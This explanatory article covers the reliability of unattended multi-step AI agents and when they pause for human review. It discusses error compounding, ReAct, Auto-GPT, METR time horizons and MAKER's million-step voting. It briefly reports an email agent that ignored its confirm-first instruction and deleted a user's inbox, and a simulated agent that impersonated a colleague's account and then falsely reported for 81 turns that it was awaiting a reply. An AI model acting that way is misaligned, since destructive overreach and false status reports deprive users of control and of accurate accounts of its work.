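# Multi-step AI agents that run unattended, and when they should stop to ask a person

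## What multi-step agents are and how they can stop

A multi-step AI agent is a computer system that uses a language model to carry out a task as a series of actions, such as searching a database, editing files or sending messages. People use agents to write software, answer customers and sort email. Some agents work from the first instruction to the final result without human involvement. Others pause for someone to approve an action, answer a question or repair a mistake. Which design is better depends on how often the agent goes wrong, how serious its mistakes are and how disruptive the pauses are.

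### Chains, agents and runs

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text that plausibly follows it. It can act only through tool calls. In a tool call, the model writes a request in a fixed format (for example, the function name "look_up_order" and an order number), and ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input as more text.

A shop that receives refund requests by email might handle each one in five steps: read the email, look up the order, decide whether to refund the customer, pay, and reply. A developer can automate this as a chain, which is a fixed sequence of model calls where each output becomes the next input. An agent has the same tools but no fixed sequence. The model reads the email, picks a tool, reads the result and picks again, in a loop that ends when the model finishes or something stops it. If the customer forgot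 the order number, an agent might search by name and address, even though nobody programmed that step.

*Building effective agents*, a guide by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, makes the same distinction but uses "workflow" for any system that follows a path fixed in code. It recommends chains for tasks that split cleanly into fixed parts, and agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps. A run is one execution of either kind of system, from the instruction to the final result or stop, so in the shop each email is handled in one run.

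### How errors compound

If each step of a run succeeds independently with probability p, and one failed step ruins the result, a run of n steps succeeds with probability p^n. A refund agent that gets each step right 95% of the time handles 77% of its five-step runs correctly, but only about 36% of its 20-step runs. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, quotes Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, who used the same two numbers and called the result "chaotic".

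*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to show that the chance of success falls to s after ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For a 50% chance, that allows about 69 steps at p = 0.99 and about 693 at p = 0.999. Cutting the error rate per step to a tenth makes the feasible run about ten times as long, so improvements that look tiny on short tests can matter a great deal on long tasks. Voting among several model calls, as in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), works by raising p. But a 50% chance of success is too low for paying out money. If the shop wants 99% of its runs to end correctly, even an agent with p = 0.999 can take only about ten steps.

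The same idea works with time in place of steps. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, records how long humans need for each task in its test suite. Ord (2025) found in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need explained METR's data roughly as well as METR's own curve. Each agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

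### Where the formula misleads

Agents can notice an error and repair it. A refund agent that opens the wrong order may find that the customer's name doesn't match, and search again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple probability model, with illustrative rather than measured numbers, to show how much this could matter. At each step, a run without errors has a 3% chance of picking one up, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing for good. Without repair, about one in ten runs survive 100 steps. If the agent also has a 25% chance per step of repairing the error, about six in ten survive.

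Evidence on whether agents repair their errors in practice is less encouraging. Wang and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs from six systems in which several agents worked together. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The study doesn't report that people checked the annotations. It also covers only failures, so it can't show how often agents repair an error and go on to succeed. Agents do seem to be getting better at this. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compared transcripts of failed runs and found that a newer model adapted to mistakes much better than an older one, which had repeated failed actions.

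The chance of an error can also change during a run. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with number values and asked them to keep a running total. They then inserted wrong totals into the history. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect.

The formula also underestimates success when failures are correlated. Suppose half of the shop's emails are easy, with p = 0.99, and half are confusing, with p = 0.90. The average is 0.945, so the formula predicts that 32% of 20-step runs succeed. The true figure is 47%, because failures are concentrated in the confusing half and most runs in the easy half succeed. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) found a gap in the same direction in *APIFlow-Bench*. They work at Postman, a company that sells tools for connecting software, and tested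 19 models on chains of up to 20 dependent subtasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single subtasks, which predicts a pass rate of about 35% over 20, but it passed 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which did not check every intermediate step. Wan and colleagues attribute the rest to correlation, since a model that copes with the early part of a task tends to cope with the later part.

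Averaging over easy and hard tasks also makes it difficult to tell whether the risk of failure rises or falls as a run continues. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew his constant failure rate and accepted a new analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the rate falls over time. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agent failures, suggests the opposite, that success drops faster than a constant rate would predict because agents rarely undo early mistakes. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's success curves cannot settle the question, because a mixture of tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, produces the same kind of curve as a falling rate. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. For five models in one METR release, they point towards a rising rate, but only under assumptions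 that Zhao says cannot be verified from the data.

So p^n is a reasonable baseline, and its general shape holds up fairly well. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), geometric decay fitted better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But p^n forecasts poorly when p is measured on isolated steps. GPT-5.5's result over 20 subtasks corresponds to a p of about 0.984, well above the 0.949 it scored on isolated subtasks. A refund agent's reliability over 20 steps therefore has to be measured by running it for all 20.

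### Five ways to stop for a person

A run can stop for a person when it reaches a gate set in advance, an action triggers a rule, the agent asks a question, a monitor raises an alarm, or the person interrupts it.

A gate is the simplest of these. Schluntz and Zhang use the word for a programmed check between two steps of a chain, but a person can also do the checking. For example, no refund goes out until an employee clicks "approve". Nobody has to work out which cases are risky, but the employee must open every case, whether the refund is €4 or €400. An agent that chooses its own steps may also have no obvious place for a gate.

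A rule makes the agent pause before a particular kind of action, whenever it comes up in the run. The software around the model checks each tool call before carrying it out and holds, for example, any payment above €100. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, suggests letting agents read data freely, asking one reviewer to approve low-risk changes, and requiring stricter approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. OpenAI gives similar advice, according to BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows*, and uses large refunds as an example of a decision to hand to a person. Rules cover only what somebody foresaw. A €100 limit doesn't stop fifty mistaken payments of €99, or a reply that promises a customer money the shop doesn't owe.

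An agent can ask a person about cases that no rule anticipated. If a customer has two recent orders and writes "please refund my order", the agent can ask an employee which order the customer means. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* includes the ability to halt on failure and return control to the user in its definition of an agent. Agents that have this ability may still not use it. Wan and colleagues gave their agents one tool for asking for clarification and another for reporting that they were stuck. The agents used either tool in seven of 219 failed runs on chains of 20 subtasks. That is defensible, since those tasks could be solved without help. But on another group of tasks, which none of the 19 models ever passed, the agents stopped in 8 of 1,710 attempts. They nearly always submitted a wrong answer instead.

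A monitor is a separate program, often another model, that watches for trouble so that the agent doesn't have to. It follows the agent's actions as they happen and either halts the run or alerts a person. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* argues that the need for a monitor grows with the stakes, the number of irreversible actions, and the agent's freedom to combine tools and keep memories. It also warns that a badly calibrated monitor may swamp people with alarms or miss critical failures. An alarm also needs an effective response. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, an agent or an automatic check flagged a problem 31% of the time, but no response fully removed the error. The alarms went back to the same agents, which typically made a new plan but kept the false belief behind the old one. No people took part in those runs, so whether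 a person would have done better is an open question.

Last, the person can interrupt, but only if somebody is watching and acts quickly. Goldman describes how Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, told her email agent to ask for confirmation before acting. This worked for weeks in a test inbox, but in her real inbox the agent lost the instruction and began deleting everything, and Yue had to run to her computer to stop it. Her instruction was text in the model's input, and text can drop out of the input during a long run. A rule in the surrounding software does not depend on what remains in the input, which is a good reason to put the important stops there.

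A system that runs to completion has none of these. The refund agent pays, replies and moves on to the next email, and the shop learns about a mistake from its accounts or from an angry customer. This can be sensible when somebody checks the results afterwards and can undo them, but it can also go wrong in strange ways. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

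### The two costs

Each of these designs trades uncaught errors against human time and delay. Suppose the shop gets 200 refund requests a day, the agent decides 5% of them wrongly, and a review takes two minutes. If an employee reviews everything and, optimistically, catches every mistake, no wrong refund goes out, but the reviews take almost seven hours. If she reviews only the 20 requests above €100, she needs 40 minutes. If errors are spread evenly, nine of the ten wrong decisions go through, all on requests for €100 or less. Reviews also add delay, since a request that arrives on Friday evening may wait until Monday.

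AWS warns against applying the same oversight to every action, because this delays routine work or lets serious actions through with too little review. It also warns against approvals without a time limit or a fallback, since an agent can then wait indefinitely for an unavailable reviewer.

A more accurate agent makes fewer errors and needs to ask for help less often, but two agents with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human review. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which two systems differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy when working alone. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. Presumably the second was better at picking out the cases it would get wrong. How much review is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error would do compared with the burden of asking.

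Engineers studied the trade-off between making errors and referring cases to a person long before language models. *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (C. K. Chow, 1970) analyses machines that recognise patterns such as printed characters and have a reject option, which lets them decline to answer so that a person can inspect the case. Chow showed that the best rule is to reject whenever the probability of the likeliest answer falls below a fixed threshold. No other rule makes fewer errors for the same share of rejected cases. The proof assumes that the machine's probabilities are correct, and a language model's may well not be. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank at MIT, sets out ten levels of automation for remote-controlled undersea vehicles. At the lowest level the human makes every decision, and at the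 highest the computer does the whole job and chooses whether to tell anyone. At level five the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves, as when a refund agent waits for a person to approve a payment. At level six it announces the action in time for the human to stop it. A refund agent that pays first and always reports afterwards is at level seven.

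## Auto-GPT and the prompt chains that came before it

Early research on prompt chains kept a person involved. *AI Chains* (Wu, Terry and Cai, 2022) proposed chaining for tasks that a language model handled badly in one go. The models of the time could soften the tone of a paragraph or suggest ways to improve a presentation, but they gave mediocre results when a single prompt asked for both. The researchers split such a task into steps, each with its own prompt, and let the user read and change the output of one step before the next step used it.

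### Chains that people could edit

Wu and colleagues reviewed 73 existing demonstrations to find steps that a model could manage, and identified eight operations. One is classification, which sorts an input into categories, such as questions that have an answer and questions that don't. In three others, the model produces new material by answering a factual query, writing creatively or listing ideas. In the remaining four, it reworks existing text by extracting information, rewriting the text, splitting it into points, or composing several points into one text.

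Their main example starts with blunt feedback that a speaker named Alex has too much text on his slides, meanders, and doesn't engage with his audience. The user wants a friendly paragraph with suggestions for each problem. The model first splits the feedback into a list of three problems. It then produces suggestions for each one, such as using more graphics on a crowded slide. Each problem gets a separate model call, so the suggestions for one can't influence those for another. The third step turns all the problems and suggestions into a paragraph. When the researchers asked the same model to do everything in one call, it wrote something impersonal, without concrete suggestions for all three problems.

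If the first step misses a problem, the user can add it to the list. She can also delete a suggestion she dislikes after the second step, so it never reaches the paragraph.

Wu and colleagues tested this with 20 employees of a large software company, none of them machine-learning experts. Each person worked on either the feedback for Alex or a set of English-French flashcards for a trip to Paris. They did the task twice, once with a ready-made chain and once with a plain text box, both using the same model. Two judges who didn't know which tool had produced which result compared each pair. One preferred the result from the chain 85% of the time and the other 80%. Participants rated their control over the system at 6.2 out of 7 with the chain and 4.5 with the text box. They took 14.6 minutes with the chain and 12.4 without it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

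People using the text box reran the model without changing anything 51% of the time, hoping for a better result, compared with 36% of the time with the chain. When they made edits in the chain, they were usually correcting something the model had written. Nine of the 20 participants found the chains more complex and harder to learn, and four had trouble seeing how a change in the middle would affect the end.

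The study was small, and the researchers chose tasks they expected to be hard for a single prompt. The judges also compared work that a person and a model had produced together, so the study can't separate the benefit of splitting up the task from the benefit of having somebody correct the pieces, or show how well the chains would have done unattended.

Building a chain had its own difficulties. In *PromptChainer*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) made a tool for drawing chains on a screen and tried it with three designers and a developer at Google. All four built working chains, averaging five or six steps. One participant's story writer made an outline and then wrote a paragraph for each point separately. The story introduced Morris, who hates eating flies, and ended by hinting that nothing tasted as good as flies. Checking each paragraph alone could not have caught this contradiction. In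 another participant's music chatbot, one step listed possible artists and songs, and it became unclear which item in the later steps belonged to which original message.

Small changes could also break a later step. The story's author wanted it to finish with "The End", so he made those words the last point of the outline, and the next step produced a paragraph that repeated them over and over. He fixed it with a line of ordinary code. He also built in a step where he picked and edited one of the chain's three candidate outlines before the model wrote any paragraphs. The study had four participants, so it doesn't show how common such problems are, but it does show why people wanted to look inside a chain while it ran.

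### ReAct lets the model choose the next step

The designer of a chain has to know the steps in advance. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) lets the model choose them during the run. The method, short for reasoning and acting, is a loop of thoughts, actions and observations. A thought is text the model writes to work out what to do, and it changes nothing outside the model. An action is a tool call, and an observation is its result.

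In the paper's notation, the model at step t receives the context c_t = (o_1, a_1, ..., a_(t-1), o_t), which is every observation and action so far, and picks the next action a_t. ReAct enlarges the set of possible actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is all possible text. An action from L, called a thought, returns no observation but is added to the context, so the model can use it in later steps. The researchers put one to six worked examples in the prompt of PaLM, a Google model, and it continued the pattern without being trained to do so.

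For factual questions, the model had three actions: search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on that page, and finish with an answer. Suppose the question is which of two magazines is older. The model writes the thought that it needs both founding years, then searches for the first magazine. The observation is the opening of the Wikipedia article, which gives the year as 1844. The model then searches for the second magazine, which started in 1989. It writes that 1844 is earlier than 1989 and finishes with the first magazine's name. If a search finds no page, the software returns a list of similar titles, and the model can try one of those.

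ReAct's results were mixed, with larger gains on longer tasks. On questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia article, it got 27.4% exactly right, slightly less than the 29.4% that PaLM achieved by reasoning without any tools. It did better at checking claims against Wikipedia, scoring 60.9% to PaLM's 56.3%. In ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated house where finding and using an object can take more than 50 steps, the model won 71% of its games with the best ReAct prompt and 45% with the best prompt that had actions but no thoughts. On a simulated shopping site, ReAct bought a product that met every requirement 40% of the time, compared with 30.1% without thoughts and 59.6% for human experts.

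Yao and colleagues also tried a rule for when the model should stop relying on its own knowledge. They had PaLM answer each question several times without tools. If no answer won at least half the votes, they took this as a sign of low confidence and switched to ReAct, which could search. This raised the score on the multi-article questions to 34.2%. On checking claims, it scored 64.6%, the best result of any prompt they tried on that task. The rule closely resembles Chow's reject option, except that it sends doubtful cases to a search tool instead of a person.

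The researchers then read a sample of 50 failed ReAct runs on those questions. In 47% of them, the model made reasoning errors, which included getting stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. Another 23% failed because searches returned nothing useful. The researchers cut runs off at seven steps because extra steps did not improve the results.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later disputed the reason for ReAct's gains. It attributes them to worked examples that closely resembled the test tasks, and reports that even swapping in synonyms could hurt performance. If that explanation is right, the 71% in ALFWorld is weak evidence of how the same model would have handled an unfamiliar task. Even so, *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) still describes the ReAct loop as a general way to combine reasoning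 with tool calls.

### How Auto-GPT worked

ReAct's test environments were harmless by design. The model could read Wikipedia but not edit it, and its orders didn't go to a real shop. Auto-GPT ran a similar loop on ordinary users' computers, with real internet access. According to IBM's *What is AutoGPT?*, Toran Bruce Richards, founder of the software company Significant Gravitas, released it on 30 March 2023. It used OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

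An Auto-GPT user gave the agent a name, a role and a list of goals. Tebbs (2023), in *AutoGPT's Prompt*, reproduced the prompt that the software sent to the model for an agent called Entrepreneur-GPT. Its goals were to increase net worth, grow a Twitter account, and develop and manage several businesses autonomously. None of these goals has an obvious end point.

*Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, reproduces a fuller version of the prompt. A list of 20 commands followed the goals. The agent could search the web, read and delete files, run Python programs, start other agents, send tweets, do nothing, or declare the task complete. The prompt also told the model to save anything important to files immediately, because its short-term memory held only about 4,000 words. The software stored earlier replies and results in a longer-term memory and put text from it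 back into the prompt.

Each reply had to give, in a fixed format, a thought, the reasoning behind it, a plan, some self-criticism, a summary for the user, and one command. In the post's example, the goal was to write a short story about flowers. The model planned to research what flowers symbolise, and its self-criticism was a reminder to avoid plagiarism and clichés. The post's author doubted that the self-criticism was needed, but removing the reasoning caused problems. Auto-GPT's *Usage*, an early guide, describes an optional mode in which the agent checked its actions against its goals before continuing. It warns that this mode costs more because the model processes more text.

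The software then displayed the command and, by default, waited for the user. *Auto GPT*, a copy of the project's early instructions, lists the user's choices. Typing "y" authorised one command, "y -N" authorised N of them, and "n" ended the program. The user could also type feedback, which the software sent to the model in place of a result. After running a command, the software added the result to the history and prompted the model for the next command.

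These settings gave the user very different amounts of control. With "y", the user saw every command before it ran, which is level five on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. With "y -5", the user approved the command on the screen and the next four without seeing them first. Continuous mode ran commands without asking for approval. AutoGPT's later user guide says this mode is "NOT recommended" and may cause the agent to run forever or take actions the user would not normally authorise. The user could cap the number of steps in advance or press Ctrl+C to stop the program. The later version also saved the agent's state, so the user could resume it or return to a checkpoint, and by default it confined the agent to one folder.

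A step limit stops an endless loop, but it doesn't restrict what the agent does before reaching the limit. If the tenth command sends an embarrassing tweet, a limit of 50 steps doesn't prevent it. A checkpoint doesn't help either, because restoring the agent's memory doesn't undo the tweet.

The default setting had a different weakness. The prompt included the rule "No user assistance", and none of the 20 commands let the agent ask a question, so an agent with an unclear goal had to guess. Every stop came from the surrounding software. This made the stops reliable, since they did not depend on an instruction that the model could lose, as Summer Yue's email agent lost hers. But the software could not identify which commands deserved attention, so it showed the user the same approval prompt before a web search as before a deletion or a tweet. The more of these prompts the user had to answer,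 the less thought she was likely to give each one.

### Where Auto-GPT went wrong

The post *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt* describes a night of running the flower story through GPT-4 by hand. Several of the faults it reports were in the software around the model. Each reply appeared in the next prompt twice, once from memory and once from the conversation history, which wasted scarce space and gave the model repeated text to work from. The agent searched the web for the meanings of flowers and then started a second agent to think of story ideas, but the software didn't pass on the search results. To choose the best of eight ideas, the model wrote a program to find the highest rating in a list, though it could have made the choice directly.

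The developers knew the model could lose sight of its goal, so they ended every prompt with a reminder to determine the next command. Without it, the memories and past messages earlier in the prompt could distract the model from its task. The guide's warning about running forever implies that getting stuck was also a known risk, and ReAct had already shown the same weakness in a much simpler setting. In continuous mode, nobody was there to notice either problem, and errors compounded as the run went on.

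The forum post covers one small task and gives no success rate, so it is better evidence of how Auto-GPT could fail than of how often it did. Another user in the discussion complained of unnecessary model calls and said the system was chaotic without better control over its flow.

The author's simpler replacement removed the calls from one agent to another, which cut the number of model calls by about half. He considered his key addition to be a command called "ask", which let the agent put a question to the user and wait for the answer.

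### What changed after GPT-4

Auto-GPT's loop is close to the one agents use today, and much of the progress since has come from better models. The most widely cited measure of that progress is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which METR predicts it will succeed 80% of the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the agent spends working.

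To calculate a model's time horizon, METR runs the model about eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. METR then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the time a person takes on the task. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

In estimates published in January, METR (2026) gives GPT-4 a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes, meaning that it completes tasks of that length half the time. An agent with that horizon had little prospect of developing and managing several businesses. The figure for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, is at least 16 hours, more than 270 times as long. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the rise in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, both of which Auto-GPT needed in continuous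 mode.

But a 50% success rate is a low standard for an agent that nobody is watching. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is 3 hours 6 minutes, about a fifth of its 50% horizon, and the gap can be wider. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, about the same as older models. Although Opus 4.5 set a record on METR's 50% chart, somebody who needed 80% reliability would have noticed little improvement.

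Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon further. The fitted curve is 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where t is the time a person takes on the task, h is the 50% horizon and b controls how steeply success falls. The two figures for Mythos Preview imply a b of about 0.85. If the curve kept that shape, the model would reach 95% success only on tasks of about half an hour, and 99% on tasks of about four minutes, roughly the length at which GPT-4 succeeded half the time. These are extrapolations and could be far off. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that there is no data at 95% or 99%, although reliability is the main problem with these systems.

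The estimates are also uncertain at the top of the range. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). To place a model on the curve, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes, and Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest. The tasks in METR's original suite took humans between one second and 16 hours (METR, 2025, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*), so a model with a horizon of 16 hours or more has reached the limit of what they can measure. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports that METR called measurements at that level noisy.

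METR's choice of tasks is a more serious limitation for unattended work. Every task must be one that a program can score automatically, and Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, stresses METR's own admission that mistakes carry a penalty in very few of them. An agent that breaks a program during a test can usually try again, but one that sends the wrong email can't undo it. Time horizons measured this way probably overstate how long an agent can safely work alone on tasks with irreversible actions.

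Newer evidence points in the same direction, though it comes from data that companies chose to release. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI and Google data to argue that AI systems manage much shorter tasks in those companies' real work than the benchmarks suggest. He writes that the length of OpenAI's internal tasks that AI systems can complete at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

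METR published a study on 5 November 2026, after more than two months of work inside Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at nearly twice their earlier pace, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the figure. Staff told METR that AI still advanced their research mainly as an assistant, with fully autonomous contributions playing a smaller part.

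## How MAKER completed a million steps without a person

Developers can make long unattended runs more reliable by using better models or by correcting a model's mistakes at every step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025), by Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at the technology company Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin, describes MAKER, a system that takes the second approach. MAKER solved a puzzle in 1,048,575 moves without an error, and no person chose or checked the moves. The researchers call each model call a "microagent", but MAKER is a chain, since its code fixes the sequence of calls in advance.

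### One move at a time

The puzzle, Towers of Hanoi, has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes on the first peg. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Ten disks take 1,023 moves and 20 take 1,048,575.

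Researchers at Apple had used the puzzle to test reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. According to *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), Cognizant's own account of MAKER, those models solved small puzzles perfectly but failed completely beyond about eight disks. An eight-disk puzzle takes only 255 moves, but each model had to produce the whole solution itself, so a single mistake made the solution wrong.

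MAKER makes separate model calls for each move. The prompt gives the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a procedure to follow. If the previous move did not involve disk 1, the smallest disk, the model must move disk 1 one peg clockwise. Otherwise it must make the only legal move that does not involve disk 1. Repeating these two rules solves the puzzle for any even number of disks. The model replies with a move and the position it leads to, and ordinary software puts both into the prompt for the next move.

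Just before step 950,202, for example, disk 2 had moved from the third peg to the second. The model determined that disk 1 had to move next, located it on the first peg and moved it onto disk 2. The reply took 256 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

Prompts stay as short throughout the run as they were at the start, which may be why the error rate per move stayed about the same when Meyerson and colleagues tested puzzles with more disks.

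### Voting on each move

Even with the task split up, a 1% chance of error per move would almost certainly ruin a run of a million moves. MAKER therefore collects several replies for each move and counts identical replies as votes. It accepts a reply that has k more votes than any other. With k = 3, the first three replies settle the move if they are identical. If one differs, the score is 2–1, and MAKER keeps collecting replies until one is three votes ahead.

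To find the chance that the right reply wins, suppose each sample is right with probability p, and that all wrong samples give the same wrong reply. Take any sequence of votes in which the right reply wins. If it contains w wrong votes, it must contain w + k right ones, so its probability is p^(w+k) × (1−p)^w. Now swap every vote, so that right becomes wrong and wrong becomes right. In the swapped sequence the wrong reply wins, and the probability is (1−p)^(w+k) × p^w. The original sequence is (p/(1−p))^k times as likely as its swapped version, whatever w is. Every sequence has exactly one such partner, so the right reply is (p/(1−p))^k times as likely to win as the wrong one. One of them must win eventually, so the right reply wins with probability

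1 / (1 + ((1−p)/p)^k).

For a run of s independent moves, this is raised to the power s. Both results agree with the formulas that Meyerson and colleagues take from the gambler's ruin, an old problem about two players who bet until one has no money left.

With p = 0.99 and k = 3, the wrong reply wins about one move in 970,000. The run has more than a million moves, so the chance of getting every move right is only about 34%. With k = 4, the wrong reply wins about one move in 96 million, and the chance of a perfect run rises to about 99%.

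The lead needed for a 95% chance of a perfect run grows quickly as the model gets worse:

| Chance that one reply is right | Lead needed (k) | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 4 | 4.1 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 42 | 210 |

The last column is roughly k/(2p−1), because the right reply's lead grows by 2p−1 per vote on average. If p is below one half, the wrong reply is more likely to win, and a larger k increases its chances.

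The formula assumes that all the wrong votes go to one rival, which makes it pessimistic because wrong replies can differ and split their votes. It also assumes that the samples are independent and that every move is equally hard, which makes it optimistic.

### What the run cost

Meyerson and colleagues estimated each model's error rate on a sample of moves before choosing one. They picked gpt-4.1-mini, a small non-reasoning model from OpenAI. Among the proprietary models they compared, o3-mini made the fewest errors and gpt-4.1-nano had the lowest price per token, but gpt-4.1-mini had the lowest projected cost for the whole run, by thousands of dollars. An open model, gpt-oss-20B, would have been cheaper still, but the service that hosted it was less reliable. More expensive reasoning models would have cost more even if they had made no mistakes and needed only one call per move.

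The researchers used k = 3, the smallest lead that they estimated would give a 95% chance of a perfect run. This required at least 3.1 million model calls. Few moves needed more than three votes, so the first three rounds accounted for nearly all of the cost. Replies of normal length had an error rate of about one in a thousand. At that rate, the formula predicts a 99.9% chance of a perfect run. The perfect result fits that prediction, but it was a single run by the team that built the system, and one success would not be surprising even if the true success rate were much lower.

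Longer runs need only slightly more votes per move. Requiring a lead of one more vote makes a wrong decision p/(1−p) times rarer, or 99 times rarer at p = 0.99. A run a thousand times as long would therefore need a lead of six instead of four for the same 95% chance, and would cost about 1,500 times as much. The cost grows in proportion to s × ln(s). MAKER can collect the votes for one move in parallel, so the time grows only in proportion to s.

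Asking for many moves per call would cost far more. Two replies count as votes for the same answer only if all their moves match, and long replies seldom do. If each call covers m moves, the cost rises by a factor of about 1/p^(m−1), where p is the chance of getting a single move right. At p = 0.99, the factor is about 1.1 for ten moves and 23,000 for a thousand.

### Discarding confused replies

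The model's reasoning sometimes went wrong on an easy move. At step 539,011, it had to make the only legal move that didn't involve disk 1. It missed that disk 1 was on top of disk 2 and treated disk 2 as free to move. This left three apparently legal moves instead of one, and the model went over the rules repeatedly until it reached the limit of 2,048 tokens.

MAKER discards any reply that exceeds 750 tokens or has the wrong format, and asks again. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, about a hundred times as often as shorter ones. The format check also confirms that each of the 20 disks appears exactly once in the new position. In early tests, the researchers used a program to repair badly formatted replies so they could still count. They stopped because formatting mistakes often came with reasoning mistakes, and discarding a reply loses only one move's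 work.

Long replies were so rare that discarding them hardly changed the average error rate, but it helped on moves where the first two replies were both wrong. If errors were independent, the whole run should have contained at most one or two such moves. The researchers found many more when they counted long and repaired replies as votes, and discarding those replies reduced the number.

### When samples share an error

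An earlier test had suggested that the errors were independent. Meyerson and colleagues ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 moves, and no move went wrong both times. But with an error rate near one in a thousand, each run would contain only about ten errors. The test was good evidence that most errors weren't shared, but it could easily miss a few unusually difficult moves among a million.

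Step 10,241 was one of these. The right move was to put disk 2 on top of disk 13. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but some replies reversed the order of the third peg, treating disk 14, at the bottom, as the top disk. So they moved disk 13 onto that peg, where it would have landed on disk 2 and broken the rules. The right reply won after 18 votes, far more than any other move needed.

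The wrong replies also split their votes, because they gave the same move but different new positions. Some put disk 13 at the bottom of the peg and others put it at the top, so MAKER counted them as separate answers. If the positions had matched, the wrong move might have won. A few lines of ordinary code that checked whether a move was legal would have rejected all of these replies.

Increasing k doesn't help with a move that the model usually gets wrong. Suppose the model gives the right reply to one move 40% of the time and the same wrong reply 60% of the time. The right reply wins the vote 23% of the time with k = 3, and less than 2% of the time with k = 10. The run would then probably fail even if every other move were correct. The average error rate wouldn't reveal the problem, because one bad move in a million hardly changes it. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt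 between samples, or using a variety of models, so that one model's quirk doesn't affect every vote, but they did neither in the full run.

MAKER has no limit on the number of votes and no way to ask a person. A designer could add both, for example by having it stop after ten votes and alert somebody. That would have flagged step 10,241, but it would not catch a mistake that every sample makes, because the vote would be 3–0, as on an easy move.

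### How earlier errors affect later steps

MAKER's short prompts also keep most of the model's earlier mistakes out of its input. Models often get worse during a long run, possibly because the input gets longer or because it contains more of their own errors. Sinha and colleagues designed their running-total experiment to find out how much those errors matter.

In each turn of the basic version, the model added the value of one word to a running total and replied with only the new total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models nearly always got the first turn right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. The models could look up values or add pairs of numbers almost perfectly when either was the whole task, but they had more trouble keeping track of the total.

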